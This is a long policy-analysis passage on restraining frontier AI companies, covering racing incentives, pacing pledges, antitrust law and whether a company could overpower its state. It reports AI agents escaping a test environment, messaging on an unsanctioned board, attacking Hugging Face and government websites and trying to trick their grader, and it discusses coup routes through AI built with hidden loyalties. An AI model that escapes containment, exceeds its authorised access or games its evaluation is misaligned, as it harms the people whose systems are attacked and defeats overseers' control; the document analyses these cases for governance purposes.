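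Some employees went further than the letter. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Some of his former colleagues publicly agreed with parts of his warning. A resignation can alert people outside the company, but it also removes a critic from inside it. Sharma and Monalisa argue that the public should not have to depend on employees speaking out to learn that something may be wrong.

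Speaking out while still employed may be risky. In October three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed said their dismissals could discourage colleagues from raising concerns and working with independent experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). In November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen anonymous sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were divided over whether to continue developing the most advanced models. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*, which relays the report, says some researchers wanted the companies to pause training, but it is unclear how many.

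Employees could do more together than individually. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that skilled researchers are so scarce that a dozen of them could make a company negotiate by threatening to leave. American law also protects workers who act together over working conditions, even without a formal union. It might not protect a strike over a purely technical safety decision, but according to the post, companies would probably avoid dismissing people they can hardly replace.

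Employees do not always use this power to promote safety. OpenAI's staff used it in 2023 to bring back Altman. It can also make a company a less reliable party to an agreement, since a foreign government would need to know whether employees would carry out what their managers had signed. Massachusetts had the same difficulty in 1786, when it could not be sure that its militia would carry out orders.

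### When AI systems do most of the work

The employees' leverage depends on the company needing them. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to have AI systems improve their successors. If that succeeds, a walkout would no longer stop a training run. Managers could replace objectors with copies of a model, and even the dozen researchers a company depends on today might be easy to replace. Astral Codex Ten suggests treating the automation of researchers' jobs as a workplace issue and organising around it. Employees would have to win a say over automation before it weakens their position.

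A single employee with access to the records could still alert a regulator, because reporting takes knowledge rather than labour. California's law on the largest AI developers protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. But an automated laboratory might need only a few people, each chosen for loyalty, and they might not follow what thousands of AI agents were doing.

The AI systems themselves might refuse harmful orders. Anthropic says in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that people trying to seize power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate. It wants Claude to refuse such help, as a soldier or official might. But Anthropic writes the constitution and trains the model, so it could train a later version to comply. Governments may also object to such refusals, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

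An outsider would therefore need to check how the company trained the model, and have the right to check again after each new version. A promise by the founders, the trust or the staff could not replace that inspection, because the company can change the workforce that would have to honour it.

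## Can AI companies restrain one another by agreement?

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, which had bound no other company. An agreement could put the same limit on all the companies, and they have taken small steps towards one several times since 2023. Whether an agreement would last depends on how likely the others are to catch a company that cheats, and on what that company would then lose.

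### Why each company prefers to race

Suppose two companies each choose either to race, building stronger models as fast as possible, or to hold back. The table gives the first company's reward in each case, in made-up units. The second company's rewards mirror them.

| | Second company holds back | Second company races |
|---|---|---|
| First company holds back | 6 | 0 |
| First company races | 10 | 3 |

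If the second company holds back, the first gets 10 by racing and 6 by holding back. If the second races, the first gets 3 by racing and 0 by holding back. The first company therefore does better by racing in either case. The same is true for the second, so both race and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI laboratories in July.

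An agreement can attach a penalty to cheating. Suppose both companies have promised to hold back and one considers racing in secret. Keeping the promise would give it 6. Racing would give it an expected 10 minus the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. Restraint therefore holds only if the chance of detection times the penalty is at least 4. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the penalty must be at least 20, twice what the company could gain by racing alone. With an 80 per cent chance, a penalty of 5 is enough. Better inspection reduces the penalty needed, but inspection without any penalty does not deter cheating.

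The penalty for cheating can be the loss of future restraint rather than a fine, because the companies will face the same choice again. If one cheats and the other responds by racing from then on, the cheat gains 4 extra in the first round and loses 3 in every later one. Assuming the other company always notices after one round, neither gains overall by cheating as long as each values the next round at least 57 per cent as much as the present one. A company that expects its models to speed up work on their successors, making a short lead permanent, has little reason to care about later rounds.

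An agreement becomes more fragile as more companies join it. If six companies sign and each is 95 per cent likely to comply, the chance that all six comply is 0.95 to the sixth power, or about 74 per cent. For that chance to reach 95 per cent, each company would have to be more than 99 per cent likely to comply. This calculation assumes that the companies decide independently. In practice, a rumour that one was cheating might tempt the rest to cheat too.

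The table simplifies the real rewards. A company that holds back alone may still attract staff and customers who care about safety, so it may get more than 0. Companies that feared disaster enough would rate a joint race below 0, and would then do better to hold back even if a rival raced. The table also leaves out the effects on everyone else. A race may bring them cheaper and better products, but it may also cause accidents that harm them.

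### From coordinated pausing to Seoul

The earliest detailed scheme is in Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023), which proposed that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and would alert the other developers, who would pause work on similar models. None of them would publish related research. They would resume once they had analysed the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Unlike a general moratorium, the scheme would stop work only when a test had found a dangerous capability.

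Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who checks and what a breach costs:

- Developers pause voluntarily, and a company that refuses faces public pressure.
- Developers agree collectively to pause. If they make the promise legally binding, a company that breaks it may be liable under the contract.
- One auditor tests several developers' models and tells all of them when a model fails.
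- The law requires tests and pauses, probably with fines for those who disobey.

Alaga and Schuett leave open what result counts as failing and how similar two models must be for both to be paused. A company with a product to launch would have reason to dispute both points. They cite a survey in which 93 per cent of 51 experts thought laboratories should pause if they found "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but the experts could agree on that phrase without agreeing on a threshold. A pause also cannot recall a model that its developer has already published for anyone to download.

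In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting out the level at which it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Each company chose its own level, so two companies could keep the same promise while accepting very different risks.

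No outside body was responsible for checking whether companies kept the Seoul commitments. The companies had until a summit in Paris in February 2025 to publish their frameworks, and several missed the deadline and faced only some criticism. California law has since required the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but the fine is at most $1 million per violation, far too little to deter companies worth hundreds of billions.

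### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry slow down (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about controlling powerful ones. He changed his mind because AI systems were helping to build their successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test in July. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

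His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take without anyone else's consent.

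The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess models during and after training. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison slightly overstates the strength of his scheme, because a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can later send them away, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors.

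Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But their leaders did not all endorse the same thing. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow and suggested companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Only the promise to admit evaluators was specific enough for an outsider to tell whether a company had broken it.

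Evaluators are the most useful part of the September pledges because they raise the chance of detection, but their value depends on their independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example, receives money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator has an obvious reason to be lenient when its client can end such a contract.

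After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR nevertheless published an estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of a year earlier, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. A company intent on looking cautious might have preferred to keep that quiet. METR could detect the acceleration but had no power to slow it.

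### The White House accord

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who had rejected calls for a slowdown. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team confirm that the monitoring works. An external auditor would then assess the same controls, and an independent committee of the company's board would receive the reports and make sure managers fix any problems.

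The six companies made similar promises at the same lunch and agreed to meet to work out common standards. The promises do not limit how powerful a model may become or how fast a company may build it. No company's promise depends on the others keeping theirs, so in Deudney's terms the companies did not bind one another.

The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Görgen objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company. The executives made only a "morally binding" commitment, and House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for breaking it but did not specify them.

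In the game, a good auditor could make detection almost certain without changing the outcome, because the penalty is close to zero. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg defended the accord as a significant step that should give people more confidence in the technology. That is reasonable for accidents, since a company that wants to avoid them benefits from knowing when its controls fail. But a company in competition may knowingly take a risk because it decides the lead is worth it.

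### Six weeks and fourteen days

Two months later Amodei announced further steps that Anthropic would take alone. The company had planned to begin pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next frontier model in November. It postponed the start by at least six weeks, to January, to better protect the model's files and improve its behaviour. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

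Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day wait between finishing a frontier model and using it in research on later models, according to Infocom, a Greek technology publication. The wait would give researchers time to find a model's faults before using it to develop others. It is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants a law to require, presumably because a company that waits alone puts itself at a disadvantage.

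Six weeks is a real concession by his estimate, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay could therefore use up as much as a quarter of a six-month lead over China. Anthropic's shares still rose by nearly 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading is weak evidence of what restraint costs.

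The embedded evaluators are well placed to see whether Anthropic starts training early. If it does, it breaks no contract with its rivals and owes them nothing. Shareholders might sue if its public statements turned out to be false, but it can openly change its mind at any time. These steps therefore resemble a player holding back in the first round of a repeated game to see whether the other player follows.

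OpenAI replied on the same day with a proposal for shared limits. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want the laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with safeguards in place before each increase. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* adds that OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. OpenAI had begun to publish its own progress on this measure, which competitors would find useful.

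A common measure matters because nobody can detect a breach of an undefined limit. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is an awkward choice. Two companies' scores are comparable only if both test on the same text and neither has trained on it. A model can also become much more dangerous through later training in using tools or breaking into computers, with little change in its perplexity on ordinary text. OpenAI would use other tests too, and an agreement would probably have to rely mainly on those.

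### The obstacle in competition law

AI companies that agreed to slow down together could break American competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to delay better products looks much like a pact to restrict output. Companies that fix prices also gain by not competing with each other, at their customers' expense, so a judge could not tell a safety pact from a cartel just by whether the companies profit.

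US antitrust penalties are far heavier than anything in the voluntary pledges. Executives who join a cartel can go to prison for up to ten years, and its victims can sue for three times their losses. Good motives offer little defence. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court replied that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous.

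*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that existing legal protections only partly cover such arrangements. The main one is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which treats joint research leniently and limits damages for ventures that notify the government. It suits companies that want to develop a safety test together. A pause is much harder to fit under the Act, because the Act is meant to encourage research and a pause is an agreement to do less of it.

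An article in Lawfare argues that legal uncertainty discourages laboratories from cooperating on safety, and that a coordinated pause is the hardest case. It quotes one leading company as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Even such a public offer carries some risk, since prosecutors can argue that competitors used public statements to reach an understanding.

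The companies and the government have several ways round the obstacle:

- A company can act alone and hope that others copy it. Parallel decisions are lawful if nobody has agreed to make them, which may be one reason why Anthropic announced its delay as its own choice.
- The companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which it says whether it would challenge a plan. The letter does not stop customers, start-ups or state governments from suing.
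- The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives them a defence against competition suits. The government used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Nobody has tested whether it could cover a slowdown, and Trump would have to want one.
- Congress can exempt safety agreements, or impose the limit itself so that the companies have nothing to agree about. Companies may lawfully lobby together for such a law.

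A shared auditor could reduce the risk in any of these arrangements. Laboratories that check one another have to exchange training plans, which is suspicious among competitors. An auditor could see everyone's plans and report only whether each company has kept to the limit. Alaga and Schuett suggested such a third party for this reason in 2023. An auditor would not protect the companies if the limit itself were unlawful.

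Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Altman's reply to Amodei partly supports this, because he said OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for an exemption or a new law. A company can admit evaluators, report incidents and delay its own models without either. A binding limit on the pace of every laboratory probably requires one or the other, and it is the only one of these measures that would solve the prisoner's dilemma.

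### Can a company answer for what its agents do?

A penalty can deter a company only from conduct it can control. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when about 1,200 agents, which the company thought it had isolated, escaped their test environment. Roughly 95 per cent ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Holland & Knight. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. They also tried to trick the program grading them. METR, which investigated the incident, concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

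Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the prospect of AI rapidly improving itself to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and urged the companies to slow down together.

Other companies have had the same problem as OpenAI. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar break-ins by models from Meta, Google and Anthropic. Anthropic found its three cases by searching 141,000 test runs. Google disclosed its own, from May, only after The Wall Street Journal asked in September. In most of these cases the companies had set up the tests badly. Penalties can discourage such carelessness, but they do less to stop agents from escaping a test environment that the developer had good reason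 to trust.

A company can promise conduct regarding its AI systems, such as delaying a training run or waiting 14 days, or it can promise a result, as the signatories of the White House accord did when they promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A company can keep the first kind of promise by giving or withholding an order, but the evidence from 2026 suggests that no frontier company can be sure of keeping the second. OpenAI, for example, admitted a new intrusion on 20 September, weeks after it had announced extra safeguards.

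OpenAI did not always know that its agents had broken in. The independent laboratory Transluce found that they had reached websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission without the company noticing. Even an honest company cannot report a breach it has missed, so outsiders need to be able to check. Rivals would also struggle to tell an accident from cheating. If one laboratory's agents seized computing power in breach of an agreement, the others might conclude that the laboratory had ordered it and start racing again.

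OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging. In late September it halted the model's planned release after its researchers raised safety concerns. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI held the model back at some commercial cost, though no agreement obliged it to. The decision shows that a company can keep a promise about what it sells even when it cannot fully predict what its model will do.

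Holding back a model's release does not remove the danger. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on a model that OpenAI had never released. Musk's version of pacing, in which research continues and companies delay only public releases, would not have prevented that attack. An agreement that covered the most serious accidents would have to limit what companies train and test internally, which is also what rivals find hardest to see.

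### Self-policing and its critics

One criticism of the industry's proposals is that the companies want too much regulation. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel, because costly rules favour companies that can already afford lawyers, auditors and evaluators, and might shut out start-ups and free models. This is a fear of regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees. Rules that covered only the largest developers would spare most start-ups, but they would still apply to a rival that was about to become large, which incumbents would be glad to slow down.

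Görgen objects that the companies want to regulate themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would decide, among other things, how companies should report incidents. Yet OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system, and did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Days later it published its own reporting rules with a list of incidents that omitted the case. Foreign governments are not included in the companies' meetings, although their systems are among those the agents have attacked.

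History gives some support to these doubts. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA research, with Boeing's 737 Max. Boeing was under pressure to catch up with Airbus and hid the new aircraft's limitations, which led to fatal crashes. The biologists were competing for prizes and reputation, while Boeing had billions of dollars of orders at stake. American regulators had also let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, so it is reasonable to worry that the accord has no public auditor.

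The best defence of voluntary steps is that laws are slow. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that companies should set standards together while legislators work, with evaluators to verify them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei adds that a responsible company leads others to follow. When one of Anthropic's safety practices attracts a recruit, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI matched the evaluator pledge within hours, which fits his account, though refusing would also have looked bad.

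Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company has to stay near the front to pull others along, which also encourages them to race. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and doubts that the influence is worth the added racing. Amodei admits that leading the field speeds it up. He also accepts the weakness shown by the six-company calculation, arguing that a single company can put the public at risk by going back on its voluntary commitments.

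AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that, as of early December, members of both parties in Congress were drafting bills but had not agreed on a remedy. Until a bill passes, the companies could answer part of Görgen's objection by sending their auditors' reports to a government agency as well as to their own boards. They would need no exemption from competition law, and a regulator that knew of a breach could at least use its existing powers.

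## Could an AI company outgrow its state?

Congress can take its time over a remedy only if the government can still control the companies when the remedy is ready. The government can control them now. In June 2026, for example, one letter was enough to take Anthropic's newest models off the market. But a company whose AI systems improve one another might get so far ahead that no police force, army or rival could check it. Its home state could then no longer vouch for its promises, and the company would have little reason to accept limits from anyone.

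### The argument that it could

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra sets out the argument in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), starting with the remark that police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need AI to find and patch the flaws that other AI systems can find, and she expects auditors, police and armies to need it too. This assumes that defending against advanced AI requires comparable AI, which is already plausible for computer networks. It is less plausible for physical attacks, because a locked gate or an arrest still works on people who use AI.

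The leading companies are only a few months apart today. Cotra argues that if AI systems greatly speed up AI research, the same few months will separate systems of very different ability. That would require the feedback loop between better AI and faster research to be strong enough to keep going, and rivals to be unable to copy, steal or buy what the leader has before they develop it themselves.

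The leading company's AI might then be the only defence against that same AI, so we would have to rely "entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". The army and the police would depend on a single company. Alternatively, the company could keep its best system to itself and develop weapons that threaten the American military. Either could happen only if the government had no comparable AI of its own and no second supplier nearly as good.

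The company's leaders must also be able to use the AI for their own ends. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes three ways in which they might:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey them, which removes the people who might refuse an order.
- A chief executive could have one generation of AI systems build a hidden loyalty into the next, until loyal systems reached the government or the army. This needs automated research with few people watching, and auditors whose own AI is too weak to find the loyalty.
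- A few people could keep the strongest abilities in hacking, strategy and weapons design to themselves.

Forethought says that all three depend on AI far more advanced than today's. The first two also give nobody power over a government until that government uses the systems in its own offices or forces.

### What a three-month lead is worth

Cotra gives no figures, but a lead can be calculated in months of progress at the old pace by multiplying the lead in calendar time by the speed of research. If one company is three months ahead and its AI systems make research four times as fast, it will have made 12 months of progress at the old pace by the time its rival reaches the same point. If both then work at four times the old speed, the gap stays at 12 months. But if the leader has meanwhile reached sixteen times the old speed, it makes another 48 months of progress in the next three months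 while the rival makes 12, and the gap grows to 48 months.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by two of its staff, reports that the length of task AI can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, if the leader's model can complete 16-hour tasks, a rival three months behind can complete tasks of about nine and a half hours, and a rival 12 months behind can complete two-hour tasks.

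At today's pace of research, a one-year lead would probably not let an AI company overpower a government. Amodei estimates that American companies are sometimes six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, yet they pose no threat to Beijing's rule. If research ran twenty times as fast, a three-month lead would amount to five years of today's progress. A ministry three months behind would then be in the position of one using AI from 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, against AI from 2026.

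The same calculation applies to legislators. If research ran four times as fast, a bill that took 18 months to pass would arrive after the equivalent of six years of progress at the old pace.

### From a lead to power over a government

A company with better software must turn it into force, money or control over what officials know before it can govern anybody. Forethought describes four routes to a coup with military AI. The army's systems might be designed to obey one leader, they might have a hidden loyalty, someone might hack them, or someone might secretly build a force of their own. Only the last works against an army that has not yet automated. In Forethought's example, a company makes years of technological progress in months and fills factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive has the robots make thousands of small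 drones.

The company would not have to match the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. But to make weapons it would need land, machine tools, metal and electricity, which are hard to hide and slower to obtain than better software. Forethought argues that AI could still design and make weapons with no human workers to notice or report it. That would require far more and far better robots than any company has now.

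Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, also expects less visible routes to power to matter. Her article for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*, adds two: a company may become rich enough to bypass institutions, and people may lose the ability to understand what is happening in time to resist. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she imagines an America that still holds elections. Parties choose candidates with the help of AI systems biased towards the companies that run them, voters without jobs support whoever offers the best benefits, and a small group decides foreign policy. Police would have no obvious crime to investigate. This scenario requires AI to do most paid work, so that ordinary people have no labour to withhold. Hadshar says she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its present level.

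A company that outgrew its state through revenue would at least do so slowly enough to be noticed. No company today earns as much as 1 per cent of world output, according to Hadshar's article. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year. If one of them started at 1 per cent and kept tripling its revenue while the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent a year, it would pass half of world output in its fifth year. Tax officials would see this growth throughout, but by then the company might be paying most of the taxes they collect.

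For a company to overpower its government by any of these routes, several things would have to be true together:

- Its lead lasts long enough for it to build something physical, take over someone else's systems or make the government dependent on it.
- No rival can sell the government AI that is nearly as good.
- The people who know about the plan are few, or cannot stop it.
- The AI systems do what the company's leaders want.
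- Officials fail to notice, or hesitate to use force while they still could.

The fourth condition looks doubtful on the evidence of 2026. OpenAI could not keep its agents inside a test, so its managers would be rash to rely on such agents to carry out a coup. Hadshar's article argues more generally that people who seek power may hold back from using an AI that could turn on them. Better methods of controlling AI would remove the danger of accidents, but they would also remove that fear.

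### Why the state might stay ahead

A frontier model trains and runs in very large buildings that depend on a few power lines. Officials can cut the power, seize the chips and arrest the managers. Companies also need new chips from a handful of factories, so a state can slow a company down without entering its premises. Even local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

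Competition between AI companies also protects governments. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares models by Elo rating, which reflects how often people prefer one model's answer to another's. In March Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that people prefer Anthropic's model about 53 per cent of the time. The best model that anyone can download was 3.3 per cent behind the best closed one, and the research group Epoch AI estimates the lag at roughly four months. A government that lost its leading supplier could therefore switch to a model that is only slightly weaker.

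The companies also depend on the state's courts, and government departments are large customers. A company that attacked its own government would lose most of what its wealth depends on.

These protections could weaken together. Close rivals are reassuring at today's pace, but if progress were four times faster, a rival four months behind would trail by what now takes 16 months. Elo ratings also cover only released models, while companies use their best models internally for months before release, and the ratings measure preference rather than skill at hacking or research. Police can still switch off a data centre, but if the army's networks and the hospitals' computers depend on a model running there, the government would disable those too.

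The government might act long before that point. Linch, a reader who commented on Cotra's essay, thought it much more likely that the state would partly or fully nationalise the companies, or that the executive branch would dictate what their models obey. Either step would keep a company from outgrowing the state, but the danger would then come from the state itself.

### Is the feedback loop under way?

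AI systems are doing more AI research. According to Anthropic's essay, Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

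The company also gives each new model the same test of making a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. In a separate project, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of a measured gap in performance, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

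Claude is less good at deciding what to do next. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. Another copy of Claude, which knew how each session had ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's step 64 per cent of the time. When the researcher's own step had been good, models beat it only about 20 per cent of the time.

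In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its research AI performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which Epoch AI devised. It runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude's share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic recorded no work at AL5.

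If the 26 per cent of research work that Claude leads took no time and the rest went at the old speed, research would run about 1.35 times as fast, so that share does not measure how close research is to running itself. A fourfold speedup by this route would require AI to cut the time spent on three-quarters of the work to zero. Claude also speeds up much of the remaining work, so the actual speedup is probably higher than 1.35. But the work people still do limits it, and at Anthropic human code review has already become a bottleneck.

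Anthropic has since reported, in the technical documentation for a later model, that it found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. This can be consistent with METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR measured only well-specified tasks, and a company can double its speed on those without doubling its speed overall.

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, explain why such spurts may fade. If training has two stages that each need 50 units of computing, and AI cuts one of them to 5, the total falls from 100 to 55. It cannot fall below 50 until AI can improve the other stage too. The group also thinks acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities whose results are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, than in broad ones. If so, governments would face a danger from hacking sooner than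 from a private army.

The group also estimates how strong the loop is. It asks when progress would keep accelerating without any more staff or chips, and finds that three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1:

- The first is how much better algorithms become when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of 1.
- The second is how much more capable models become when algorithms improve. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the value is about 6.5.
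- The third is how much more research a company gets done when its models become more capable. Nobody has measured this well.

The third number must therefore be at least 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If the staff's claim of a fourfold gain is right, productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain over those 16 points.

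This is reassuring about the period as a whole but less so about its end. If all of the fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added about 19 per cent, which is over the threshold. The economists think the return has been rising, but that the fourfold claim is very likely too high. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### When the timing argument holds

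The case for subordinating AI companies early is that the state can control them now but may not be able to later, and that settled control takes years to establish, as Britain's long struggle with the East India Company showed. This argument holds only if the state's power over the companies will decline. If the American government will have as much power over AI companies in 2035 as it has today, it loses little by waiting, and it can learn which dangers are real before it chooses its controls.

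Forecasters disagree about how likely that is. In an August 2025 survey by METR, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. People with a strong forecasting record gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. The chance of a company overpowering a state must be lower than any of these figures, because it needs the other conditions too.

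Even a small chance that the window will close can justify measures that cost little if it stays open, such as a right to inspect unreleased models. It is a weaker reason for measures that are expensive or hard to reverse. A state also has to allow for the time a measure takes to put in place. If a law and an inspectorate need three years, a government that starts in 2027 will be too late if the window closes in 2029.

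The window could also close because a government will not act. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Trump dismissed fears about the technology's risks as "a hoax". Officials who depend on a company, or fear losing to China, may leave their powers unused until they no longer work. Several signs would show whether it is closing:

| Sign | What would suggest that the window is closing | Evidence from 2026 |
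|---|---|---|
| Automation of research | A company does a growing share of its research at AL5 | Anthropic reported 26 per cent at AL4 and nothing at AL5 |
| Strength of the loop | Each point on the capability index adds 15 per cent or more to research productivity | About 9 per cent on a rough estimate, and probably rising |
| Gap between companies | The leader's models, including unreleased ones, pull further ahead each quarter | Four companies were within 25 Elo points, but nobody publishes a comparison of unreleased models |
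| Choice of suppliers | Only one company's AI can test or defend against that company's AI | The Pentagon could drop Anthropic and buy from others |
| Human staff | Research speeds up while fewer people can follow it | People still review code at Anthropic, and this slows it down |
| Physical independence | A company owns its power supply, chip factories and robots | Laboratories still buy chips, and several rent data centres |
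| Obedience | A company delays or evades a lawful order | Anthropic obeyed an export order within hours, under protest |

Outsiders can see the last two signs themselves, but they depend on the companies for evidence of most of the others. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows how limited that evidence can be. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of its entry-level researchers. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests.

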